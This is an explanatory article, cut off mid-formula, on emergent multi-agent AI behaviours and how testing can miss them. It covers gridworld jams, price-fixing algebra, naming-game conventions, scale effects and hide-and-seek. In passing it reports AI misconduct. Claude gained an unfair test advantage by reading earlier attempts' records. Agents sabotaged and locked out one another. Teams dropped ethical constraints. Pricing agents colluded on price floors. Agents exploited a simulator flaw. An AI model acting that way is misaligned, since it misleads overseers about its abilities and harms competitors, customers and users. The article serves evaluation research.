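# Emergent multi-agent behaviours that appear only in certain configurations or after long training, and how to test for them

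## What emergent multi-agent behaviours are and what the usual tests check

Emergent multi-agent behaviour is behaviour of a group of AI agents that testing each agent separately does not reveal. For example, suppose two delivery robots each have to carry a parcel through a narrow doorway into the room where the other starts. When tested one at a time, each robot takes the shortest route and delivers its parcel. When both set out together from the same distance, they reach the doorway at the same moment and neither can pass. Neither robot backs up, because neither has ever needed to learn how. The parcels stay undelivered, although both robots would still pass their individual tests.

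An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. It may be a small trained network that steers a robot, or a large language model with tools. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the language-model kind as a model plus a harness, the code that writes the prompts, calls the tools and tracks the state of the work. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. The environment is everything the agent acts in, including any other agents. So the robot's solo test took place in a different environment from its normal work, even though the building was the same.

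Many policies come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The developer assigns numerical rewards to outcomes, the agent acts, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that earned more reward. An episode is one play-through of the environment from start to finish. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, so runs with different seeds are independent repeats. A configuration is one complete setting of everything a tester can vary, such as the number of agents, the resources, the rules, the partners, the prompts and the learning settings. The jam in the doorway depends on the configuration, since it does not happen with one robot or a wider door.

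### A definition by requirements

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a definition that a tester can apply. Take a requirement F that any behaviour either meets or fails. Write π₁ to πₙ for the policies of the n agents and π for the joint policy, meaning all of them acting together. The group has an emergent property with respect to F when

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

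where ∧ means "and". The right-hand side is the verdict from checking the agents one by one, and the left-hand side is the verdict on the group. For the robots, F is "the parcels arrive". Each robot alone meets it, so the right-hand side is true. The pair fails it, so the left-hand side is false.

The inequality also holds in the other direction. If two agents can lift a crate that neither can lift alone, the group passes where every member fails, and that is also emergence. The formula doesn't depend on surprise, so the jam counts as emergent even though an engineer with the floor plan and both routes could have predicted it. The choice of F does matter, because the same behaviour can be emergent under one requirement but not under another.

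Altmann and colleagues trace the harmful cases to two approximations. First, a designer splits a requirement for the whole group into local ones, typically a reward and a set of observations for each agent, and the split can lose part of the original requirement. The designer does this because agents usually cannot learn from the group requirement directly, since each sees only part of the world and nobody can work backwards from a good joint result to the right action for each agent. Second, a programmer or a training algorithm produces a policy for each local requirement that meets it only most of the time, or only under certain conditions.

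A single-agent test can detect a badly learned policy but not a badly split requirement, because it checks the agent against its local requirement, which already lacks whatever was lost in the split.

### Two small worlds where the split goes wrong

To show the effect, Altmann and colleagues built two gridworlds, which are maps of square cells where an agent moves one cell at a time. An agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for each target. They used planning agents, which compute a short route through the targets, and learning agents, which observe only their own position and that of their nearest target. Both kinds ignore other agents. The researchers prepared each agent alone and then put two together, as a factory might combine machines from different vendors.

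In the coin quadrant, five coins lie along a quarter circle, and two agents should collect them in as few steps as possible. The left agent starts equally far from the coin at the upper left and the coin at the lower right. If it heads for the lower right, the other agent, which is closer, gets there first. The same thing happens at each later coin, so the left agent follows its partner around the arc and never collects anything. In one example the pair took 20 steps, the length of the partner's route, so the left agent saved no steps. The pair still meets the requirement "collect every coin", and only the requirement about steps reveals the problem.

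The researchers repaired the planning agents by making the penalty for a step depend on the grid row, which broke the tie in favour of the upper coin. For the learning agents, they changed how an agent picks its target. If another agent stands on the path to a coin, the distance to that agent now counts as an extra penalty. In the example, this added 4 to the penalty for the lower-right coin and sent the left agent upwards. It took the two top coins and its partner took the other three. The researchers then tested 20 new random arrangements of 2 to 12 coins. Both kinds of agent showed the unwanted behaviour in 15 of them, and the repairs saved at least four steps on average.

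The second world, two rooms, has the same doorway problem as the delivery robots. Each agent must reach a target in the opposite room, and both start equally far from the single gap between the rooms. They meet in the gap and stay there until the episode ends at 30 steps, and neither reaches its target. For the planning agents, the researchers again changed the step costs, this time unevenly across the map, so that the lowest-cost routes no longer brought both agents to the gap at the same time. These agents then needed 16.8 steps on average. For the learning agents, the researchers added a target in a corner, which sent one agent on a two-step detour before it approached the gap, and the pair finished in 13 steps.

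The planning agents provide the stronger evidence. They chase and block just as the learning agents do, but they do no learning, so the split must be the cause, not imperfect learning. The repairs are less convincing, because someone had to see each failure before designing a fix, and Altmann and colleagues concede that the chasing could return when two paths cross only just before a coin. Training also failed completely for one of ten seeds in the coin quadrant, a seed they left out of the results, and for four of ten in the two rooms.

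Language-model teams lose requirements in a similar way, except that the work is divided in ordinary prose. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 business and software tasks. With Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, the teams did better on the business goal but worse on the developer's published rules of conduct. Human raters who scored a sample of the consultancy proposals also rated the teams' ethics lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1. The transcripts suggest this happens because a manager agent divides the work and sub-agents tend to drop any constraint that the manager left out of their part. When the task was to build a news recommender, single agents usually added hard-coded safeguards against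 misinformation, but teams almost never did.

The size of that gap depends on the model and the task. Shen and colleagues found that with the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working as a team shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks but stayed at 0.142 in the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. A team may therefore behave better when its individual agents do, but developers cannot rely on it.

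A team can also miss a requirement because no single agent is responsible for it. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes a planner, an executor and a verifier that share a budget of 20 command runs. Each run had a good reason, but together the agents used about three times the budget. Teams exceeded the budget in all five trials, and in four of five when they could see the running total. They stayed within it only when the harness refused the 21st run. Five trials are too few to tell whether seeing the total helped a little.

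### How developers usually test

Standard validation means testing on a fixed set of tasks in typical conditions, usually one agent at a time and for a short period, and reporting an average score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the process for language-model agents. The developer writes tasks with clear success criteria. A good start is 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The agent attempts each task several times, each time in a clean environment with no files left over from earlier attempts. The test harness records everything the agent does. A grader, which can be code, another model or a person, then checks the result, for instance whether a flight reservation exists in the database. The harness combines the grades into a score that the developer can compare with the score of the agent's previous version.

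To test agents that learn by reinforcement, developers pause training at regular intervals and run test episodes with the current policy. They repeat the whole training with several seeds and average the results. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) and proposed defaults: ten training runs, 32 test episodes at each check, and 2 or 20 million steps of training. More recently, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) ran these checks every 100 training episodes, on the same 50 seeds and with the same partner each time.

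Testing with a fixed partner lets researchers attribute a better score to a better policy rather than an easier teammate. Resetting the environment stops one attempt from affecting the next, and Anthropic reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the records of earlier attempts. But these precautions also remove much of what groups of agents react to, so the tests can't show how an agent behaves with a different partner or what effects build up across attempts. Average scores can also hide a rare disaster, because it barely changes them.

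The choice of tasks also matters. Many of the papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed used a single environment and only a few of its scenarios. They re-analysed published results from a StarCraft benchmark, where the algorithm QMIX had beaten another, VDN, across 14 maps. When they used only six of those maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the difference disappeared. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out a related habit among single-agent researchers, who now commonly report results on the same games they used for tuning.

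Tests of whole groups exist but are still scarce. For *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson looked at system cards in August 2026. These are the documents in which AI companies describe how they tested a model. Apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in use, a simulated contest called Vending-Bench Arena. Teams that build multi-agent products often start with small tests. Anthropic's developers first used about 20 queries to test their research assistant, in which a lead agent directs several sub-agents. That was enough to spot large improvements, but Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* warns that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how the sub-agents behave. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) recommends grading the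 joint record of all the agents and their messages and, where applicable, varying which agents take part and how they are organised.

### Training time and running time

A test can be "long" in training time or in running time. Training time is how much experience an agent has learned from before the test. Running time is how long trained agents act together while their memories and surroundings change but their weights stay fixed. An agent can train for 20 million steps without ever running for more than 30 steps at a time.

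Long training and long running time can each bring out behaviour that the other does not. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the players learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator only after enough training to work through many earlier strategies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which running time mattered. Three copies of a model were each told to translate the same program into a different language, and none knew at first about the others. Over four hours they undid each other's work and sabotaged each other. In some runs with the most capable models, one agent locked the others out but then reversed this, and the agents settled on a truce that a test ending at the lockout would have missed.

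### Wanted and harmful emergence

Emergent behaviour can be useful or harmful. Altmann and colleagues give two examples that arise from feedback between individuals: ant colonies, which forage well through local coordination, and stock-market crashes. AI agents have shown both kinds. When Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and the job of finding security flaws in open-source software, the agents built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a shared queue and had no other way to coordinate. They set up automatic requests that ran 30 times a second, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

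A test of a single agent would have predicted neither the specialists nor the flooded queue. A developer who wants to keep the specialists or avoid the flood has to test whether each still appears when the setup changes, for example with ten agents or without the forum. Giving agents a way to communicate can help or harm. Anthropic suggests a central forum as a possible remedy for the flooded queue, but in its pricing game, where agents competed as sellers, a private channel between them led to agreed price floors by the third round.

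## Why some behaviours exist only in certain configurations

A configuration can create or remove a group behaviour, mainly by setting what an agent gains from the behaviour, how many others already follow it, how large the group and its world are, and what the agents can see and do. A developer can therefore change whether the behaviour appears without editing the agents' code.

### Incentives that change sign

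Simple algebra shows where price-fixing can last. Suppose n identical sellers offer the same product and buyers always choose the lowest price. If every seller charges the price that maximises their joint profit, they earn Π per period in total, or Π/n each. A seller who slightly undercuts the others wins all the buyers and earns almost Π, but only for one period. The others then punish the cheat by selling at cost for ever, which leaves nobody with any profit.

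Whether cheating pays depends on how much the sellers value future profit. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this. With δ = 0.75, a profit of 100 in the next period is worth 75 now, and the same profit one period later is worth about 56. A seller who keeps to the cartel price for ever expects a total of

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / (n(1 − δ))

while a seller who cheats expects Π. Keeping to the cartel price is at least as good when Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

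δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Suppose the joint profit is 60 per period and the discount factor δ is 0.75. With three sellers, each earns 20 per period, for a discounted total of 80, so nobody gains by cheating for 60. With five sellers, each earns 12 per period, for a total of 48, so cheating is more profitable. The cartel can last only if δ is at least 0.67 with three sellers or 0.80 with five. With four sellers, cheating and cooperating are equally profitable. A developer might therefore test pricing agents in a market of five, where no such cartel can last, and a customer might then use the same agents in a market of three, where one can.

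Even where this condition allows stable collusion, learning agents may well end up selling at cost instead. Selling at cost is also stable for any number of sellers, because no seller gains by raising its price alone.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that trial-and-error learners respond to incentives like these. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a set time. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the other player is gone.

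The researchers trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps, varying how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed an agent, then measured how often the agents fired. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples grew back fast enough, an agent could not collect them all even when alone, so it gained nothing by removing its rival.

Leibo and colleagues checked that individual and group interests conflict in this game by matching peaceful policies from the rich worlds and aggressive policies from the poor worlds against each other. R is the average reward per agent in a peaceful pair, and P is the average reward per agent in an aggressive pair. In a mixed pair, T is the aggressive agent's reward and S is the peaceful agent's. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if there is at least one temptation,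 either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The researchers call it a sequential social dilemma because whole policies, not single moves, count as cooperating or defecting. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering had both greed and fear, which makes them Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Changing the agents also changed the outcome, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Valuing the future more makes it easier to keep to the agreement in the cartel, but it made agents in Gathering more aggressive, because firing takes time now and brings extra apples later. Larger neural networks also led to more aggression in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. But in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more by catching prey together, larger networks led to more cooperation, because the joint hunt is the harder skill. Testers therefore can't assume that a setting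 that is safer in one task will be safer in every task.

Agents can also learn completely different behaviour when the stated rewards stay the same. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, put two learning agents on a 5 × 5 grid with a stag and two plants. If both agents reach the stag together, each earns 25. An agent that reaches a plant earns 2, and one that reaches the stag alone loses 1. The researchers made eight variants with identical rewards, which differed in whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag did, and whether the stag then walked towards the nearest agent or moved at random.

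In five variants the agents learned mostly to hunt together. In the other three they learned to pick plants, and their combined reward rarely exceeded 4 out of a possible 50. The stag moved at random in all three, which makes it harder for two agents to reach it together and so makes a plant the safer choice. Yasir and colleagues attribute the failure to added complexity, but their results only partly fit this, because more randomness helped in one comparison. When the agents started in fixed places and the stag moved at random, the agents picked plants if the stag's starting place was fixed and mostly hunted if it was random.

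In the three bad variants, the agents still picked plants after the researchers tuned the learning settings and ran 12,000 training iterations instead of 1,000. Changing the start of training did work. For the first 500 iterations, plants were worth nothing and each step carried a small penalty, so hunting was the only way to earn points. The researchers then restored the original rules for another 500 iterations, and the agents kept hunting often enough to earn far more than from plants alone. Both habits can therefore last in the same game, and the training history determines which one the agents acquire, so a tester cannot predict it from the final rules and rewards alone.

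### Critical mass

Some behaviours benefit an agent only if enough others have already adopted them. For example, driving on the left is sensible where everyone else does it. A behaviour's critical mass is the share of a population that must adopt it before the rest follow. If the share is smaller than that, the attempt to change the habit fails.

Researchers study this with the naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a short list without seeing the other's choice. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) played it with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Each agent gained 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch, and saw a record of its last few turns, usually five. The prompt did not mention that the agent belonged to a population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group. Groups of 24 agents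 still settled on a single name. With three of the four models, this took at most 15 rounds of 24 turns each.

The groups also favoured particular names, which single-agent tests did not reveal. When Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M with no history, it picked M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. The difference comes from how the model reacts to a mixed history. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M 85% of the time. When the order of those two rounds was reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this gave M 56% of the choices by the third turn, and each success with M then made agents more likely to choose it again.

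To measure critical mass, Ashery and colleagues started with a group that had fully agreed on one name, then added agents committed to always using the other name. The stronger name is the one that groups tend to agree on by themselves.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn the stronger name | Committed agents needed to overturn the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
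| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker name without any push. These are old models, and the comparison between them is not quite fair because the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory and were in a larger group. But the gap between 2% and 67% is too large for a tester to assume that a threshold measured with one model holds for another.

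Critics have argued that such results may just reflect the models' training data, which includes papers on the naming game. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that memorising the game would not explain why unbiased agents form biased groups, or why small minorities can overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues had also replaced the names with random six-character strings and reworded the prompt, and the groups still reached a biased consensus. Knowing the game could still help the agents coordinate, but it could hardly give them a preference between two strings invented for the experiment.

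Even without committed agents, the opinion a group moves towards can depend on how many agents hold it at the start. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports experiments in which agents chose between two opinions. Groups that started evenly split moved towards one opinion, but the same kind of group moved to the other if a large enough majority held it at the start. This happened only with some models and some pairs of opinions. Tests that always start from an even split would miss it.

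In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Real agents usually deal with a few regular partners, and some have far more partners than others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of these contact patterns in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They cite a critical mass of 25% in experiments with human groups, and the range of 2% to 67% for AI. Their own simulations used tables of the probabilities with which four models choose each word after every possible history, instead of running live models, so they could simulate up to 100,000 agents.

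The critical mass depended heavily on the committed agents' position in the network. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, called hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents were the hubs, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they were the least connected agents. This order held in every condition.

A rough calculation from the network's structure suggests that whether the group tips depends on how often its members meet a committed agent. The average agent has 8.6 partners, but the hubs have about 55 and the least connected agents about 4. Each turn activates one link at random, so agents with more partners take more turns. Measured as the committed agents' share of all turns rather than their share of the population, the three medians are about 16% each. On a second network, where agents have more equal numbers of partners, the same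 calculation gives about 13% for all three placements. A tester who reports a threshold as a number of agents should also report the share of turns those agents took.

For most of the models, a smaller share of agents could also overturn the stronger word in a sparse network than in a fully connected one. With Microsoft's Phi-4, the share needed fell from 29% when every agent could meet every other to 13% when each had four partners. With Llama 3.1, it rose from 24% to 31%. Agents took up to 12 times longer to agree in the sparsest network.

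In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. In one of the two exceptions, fully connected groups of GPT-4o agents chose "tall" over "short" in at least 99.5% of runs, but groups in which each agent had four partners chose "short" in at least 94.5%. In another case, Llama 3.1 groups of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old" when fully connected, but always agreed when each agent had four partners. This agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the partners before every turn, so it depends on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly. A test harness that pairs agents at random would remove those repeated meetings.

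### Scale

A larger group can behave differently even if its members and rules stay the same. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, ran the naming game with groups of many sizes. A single Llama agent with no history tends to choose "straight" over "gay". Groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay" instead, but smaller groups did not, so testing four agents would have led to a wrong prediction about ten.

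Group size can change the outcome because luck matters less in a large group. In a small one, a few early matches can put a word into nearly everyone's memory, so the first choices often determine the result. In a large group, the early matches roughly cancel out, and any small, steady bias towards one word has time to take effect. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the researchers enlarged the population. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

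Physical space can have a similar effect. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated worlds from 64 × 64 to 1,024 × 1,024 cells for up to 2 million steps. The largest had over 60,000 agents. Agents survive by collecting water, energy and biomass, the material of their bodies. An agent with enough of these can produce a child, which inherits a slightly altered copy of its neural network. Behaviours that help agents survive and reproduce therefore spread through the population, even though the agents receive no rewards.

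One of the worlds is a beach. Early on, agents that wander inland cannot find their way back to the water and die there. Their biomass stays on the land, so the biomass in the water gradually runs out and the population shrinks. The survivors can escape this decline if some of them evolve to walk inland, eat the biomass there and return to drink, which the researchers call mining. The researchers gave the agents a compass and ran four populations at each grid size. Mining appeared in all four populations on each of the three grids of 256 × 256 cells or larger, in three at 128 × 128 and in two at 64 × 64. No population died out on the three larger grids, but one did at 128 × 128 and three did at 64 × 64.

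Small worlds can produce miners, but less reliably than large ones. Bejjani and colleagues also tested whether a large world is equivalent to a collection of small ones. They compared 4 worlds of 512 × 512 cells with 16 of 256 × 256 and 64 of 128 × 128, keeping the total area and total number of starting agents the same. Mining appeared in all 4 of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones, but was unreliable in the smallest, where many populations died out.

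This rules out that a large world behaves like the average of many small ones, but it does not show that large worlds work in a fundamentally different way. A 256 × 256 world has the area of 16 small 64 × 64 worlds. If each patch of that size independently had a 50% chance of producing miners, at least one patch would succeed in more than 99.99% of the larger worlds, and the miners' descendants could then spread to the other patches. A tester could still learn from many small runs that mining is possible, but the share of those runs with mining would badly underestimate how often it appears in a large world.

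The starting number of agents made no clear difference to mining. On the 256 × 256 beach, populations that began with 128 agents mined as often as those that began with 8,192, because the food supply brought all of them to a similar size within 50,000 steps. Adding agents to a small test world would therefore not have reproduced the large one.

### Available actions and information

Some behaviours are possible only when the environment gives agents the means for them. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game agreed their price floors in private messages, and the hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment needed movable boxes to wall themselves in. A developer who leaves such features out of a test to keep it simple can't find out from that test what agents do with them.

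Information can matter as much as actions. The cartel calculation assumed that sellers notice a price cut at once. Suppose instead that they need k periods to notice, during which the cheat earns the whole joint profit Π each time. The condition then becomes

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With δ = 0.75 and a delay of two periods, δᵏ falls to 0.56, which is above the 0.50 needed for a stable cartel of two sellers but below the 0.67 needed for three. A website that publishes every price immediately could therefore make a cartel of three stable.

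In the beach world, Bejjani and colleagues estimated from 192 runs at two world sizes that the compass raised the rate at which mining emerged about 35-fold, with a wide margin of error (14 to 89). The larger world raised it about sixfold. Without a compass, only one of the 20 populations in the main beach experiment developed mining, and every population on a grid of 512 × 512 or smaller died out.

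However, removing the compass did not always prevent mining. When the researchers replaced the beach with an island, three of four populations without a compass learned to mine. An agent on an island will reach water if it keeps walking in a straight line, so it needs a compass less. A developer who removes a tool to prevent a behaviour should check whether the environment offers a substitute.

Behaviour can also depend on how far agents see and how much damage their attacks do. In an ocean world where agents could attack each other, those that saw a 3 × 3 patch of cells around them behaved much like blind ones. With a 7 × 7 patch, they moved less, ate more and killed about 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 0.31 for the blind agents. A 9 × 9 patch brought no further gain. When attacks did half as much damage and no longer killed at once, agents attacked much less, so the populations grew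 larger.

### Sharp boundaries and gradual changes

We can picture a configuration as a point in a space with one dimension for each thing a tester can vary. A behaviour occurs in some region of that space. For the cartel, the boundary of that region is the curve δ = 1 − 1/n.

A tester who changes one setting at a time can miss such a region. With five sellers and a discount factor of 0.6, no cartel can last. Reducing the number of sellers to three is not enough, since three sellers need a discount factor of 0.67, and neither is raising the discount factor to 0.75, since five sellers need 0.80. The cartel becomes possible only when both settings change. Network size and grid size combined in a similar way in the beach world. Populations with the smallest neural networks all died out on the 256 × 256 grid but consistently learned to mine on the 512 × 512 grid, so a developer who tried those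 networks only on the smaller grid would have dismissed them.

Some of these boundaries may not be real, because a gradual change can look sudden if the researcher reduces it to a yes or no. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation usually comes in degrees, so they had to choose a cut-off for calling a policy aggressive. Bejjani and colleagues counted a run as mining if the biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. The first such fall was only between 11% and 16% in the four largest worlds, compared with 78% and 85% in the two smallest worlds with mining.

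A cut-off of 20% would reverse the result. None of the four largest worlds would count as mining, nor would three of the four at 512 × 512, while the counts for the smaller worlds would stay the same. The stricter cut-off would be no fairer, since a trip inland of the same length clears a smaller share of a larger beach. But the reversal shows that the finding "mining is more reliable in large worlds" depends partly on the definition of mining. The extinction results do not have this problem, because a population either dies out or survives.

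The length of a run can also create an apparent threshold. For three of their four models, Ashery and colleagues defined critical mass as the smallest committed group that succeeded within 30 rounds. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) studies simple agents that copy the majority of their neighbours while committed agents move among them. In most settings, the committed minority converted everyone if the run lasted long enough, so a "critical mass" in such a system is the size needed to convert everyone before the test ends. These agents are much simpler than language models, but any measured threshold may depend on run length in the same way.

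Other boundaries don't depend on a cut-off. Flint and colleagues wrote an equation for an infinitely large population:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Full agreement on one word is a fixed point, meaning that the shares stop changing once the group reaches it. The researchers then calculated whether a tiny disturbance would shrink, which makes the agreement stable, or grow, so that the group drifts away from it.

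For most models and word pairs, either only agreement on the stronger word was stable, or agreement on either word was. If both are stable, the starting point determines where the group ends up. For Llama and the words "less" and "more", neither was stable, and large groups never agreed. Whether a disturbance grows or shrinks does not depend on a chosen cut-off, but the group size at which Flint and colleagues call an outcome certain is less exact, because 1,000 simulations can't distinguish a probability of 100% from one of 99.99%.

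The cartel shows how a gradual change in incentives can cause a sudden change in behaviour. In the example with a joint profit of 60, a seller gains 20 by keeping to the agreement when there are three sellers, gains nothing when there are four, and loses 12 when there are five. A seller who always takes the better option therefore keeps to the agreement with three sellers and breaks it with five. Agents that still experiment, as most do during training, would probably switch more gradually as the number of sellers grows.

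The distinction affects what a tester can infer from nearby configurations. If the underlying quantity changes gradually, measuring it directly gives an early warning. For example, an agent's rate of fire in Gathering may already be rising in worlds where it is still too low to count as aggression. There may be much less warning where two agreements are both stable, because a convention can survive a test with 10% committed agents and still collapse at 15%.

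## Why some behaviours appear only after long training

Agents can train for a long time before a behaviour appears, either because they rarely try it by chance or because it doesn't benefit them until other agents have changed. A behaviour that looks settled can also disappear with more training.

### Waiting for a lucky sequence

An agent that learns by trial and error can't learn to repeat a strategy until it has tried it. Suppose a strategy needs k random exploratory moves in a row, each with probability e. If the moves are independent, the agent completes all k with probability eᵏ on each attempt, so it first tries the whole strategy after about 1/eᵏ attempts. With e = 0.01, that is a million attempts for three moves and 100 million for four.

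These are averages, and individual runs can be far from them. The chance that the strategy has not yet appeared after N attempts is (1 − eᵏ)ᴺ. In the example with three moves, it is 90% after 100,000 attempts, 37% after a million and 5% after three million. Two runs of the same configuration with different seeds can therefore first find the strategy millions of attempts apart. Learning it usually takes longer than finding it once, because one success shifts the policy only slightly.

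The calculation applies only if the first moves earn no reward by themselves. If each move earned its own reward, the agent could learn the moves one at a time, in about 100 attempts each, or roughly 300 in total instead of a million.

The wait also depends on how much the agent explores. If e drops from 0.01 to 0.005, the wait for three moves becomes eight times longer. Developers often reduce exploration on purpose during training, but it can also shrink by itself. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked a language model that learned by writing problems and solving them. Its policy entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell during training, though more slowly when the researchers trained only the solving role. An agent may therefore try fewer new things in a million attempts late in training than in a million early ones.

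### Strategies that depend on an opponent's progress

Some strategies are easy to find but useless until an opponent has learned something else. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2020) describes a chain of such strategies in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment.

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward, so the hiders have time to prepare. At each step after that, every hider gains 1 point if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. Agents also lose 10 points for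 straying too far outside the play area, and they earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents trained by self-play, in which they learn by playing against copies of themselves. Six strategies appeared in turn:

| Episodes of training | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
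| About 100 million | Seekers move ramps to the shelters and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelters on top of boxes |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Each strategy gave the other team a reason to learn the next one. Seekers have little use for ramps while the hiders are running around in the open, and hiders have no reason to lock up ramps until seekers start climbing them.

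Box surfing also relied on a flaw in the simulator. A seeker brought a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp and stepped onto the box. The simulator lets agents propel themselves even when they are not on the ground, and an agent holding the box beneath it takes the box with it, so the seeker could ride to the shelter and get in from above. The flaw was there from the first episode, but seekers had an easier way in until the hiders began locking the ramps away.

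Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, and for about 270 million episodes they would have appeared to be right. A tester who examined the agents at 150, 200 and 300 million episodes would have found the same shelters and locked ramps each time.

The timing depends on the training settings. In a separate test of scale, agents with the default settings needed 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach ramp defence. Each policy update used a batch of 64,000 short pieces of experience. Batches of 32,000 needed only slightly more episodes, but training with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. A developer who used a small batch because of limited computing power might therefore wrongly conclude that the game is harmless.

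Fewer stages appeared when the researchers randomised the environment less, and the hiders sometimes learned a simpler defence, such as running away behind a box. Giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock could greatly increase the experience needed. The main result comes from three training runs, enough to show that the sequence can repeat but too few to estimate how much its timing varies.

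Rewards for intermediate steps can make a behaviour appear sooner, as in the calculation above. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, built a version of the game with flying agents, rewarded hiders for closing doors and windows, and made the building harder in stages. The hiders learned to shut themselves in after about 2.3 million steps. Hiders trained without the stages still only ran away after 3.3 million steps. Training with this kind of help can show whether agents are able to do something, but not when they would have discovered it on their own.

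### How long pricing agents take to collude

Agents can also need long training because what each one learns keeps going out of date as the others learn. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied this with sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning.

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one entry, a Q-value, for each combination of state and action. In the main experiment, the state is the pair of prices that two sellers charged in the last period, and the action is the seller's next price. The Q-value estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and then always choosing the price with the highest Q-value. With 15 possible prices there are 15 × 15 = 225 states, so the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

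In each period, the seller either picks the price with the highest Q-value or explores by picking a price at random. It then sees its profit π and updates the entry it just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (π + δ × highest Q in the new state)

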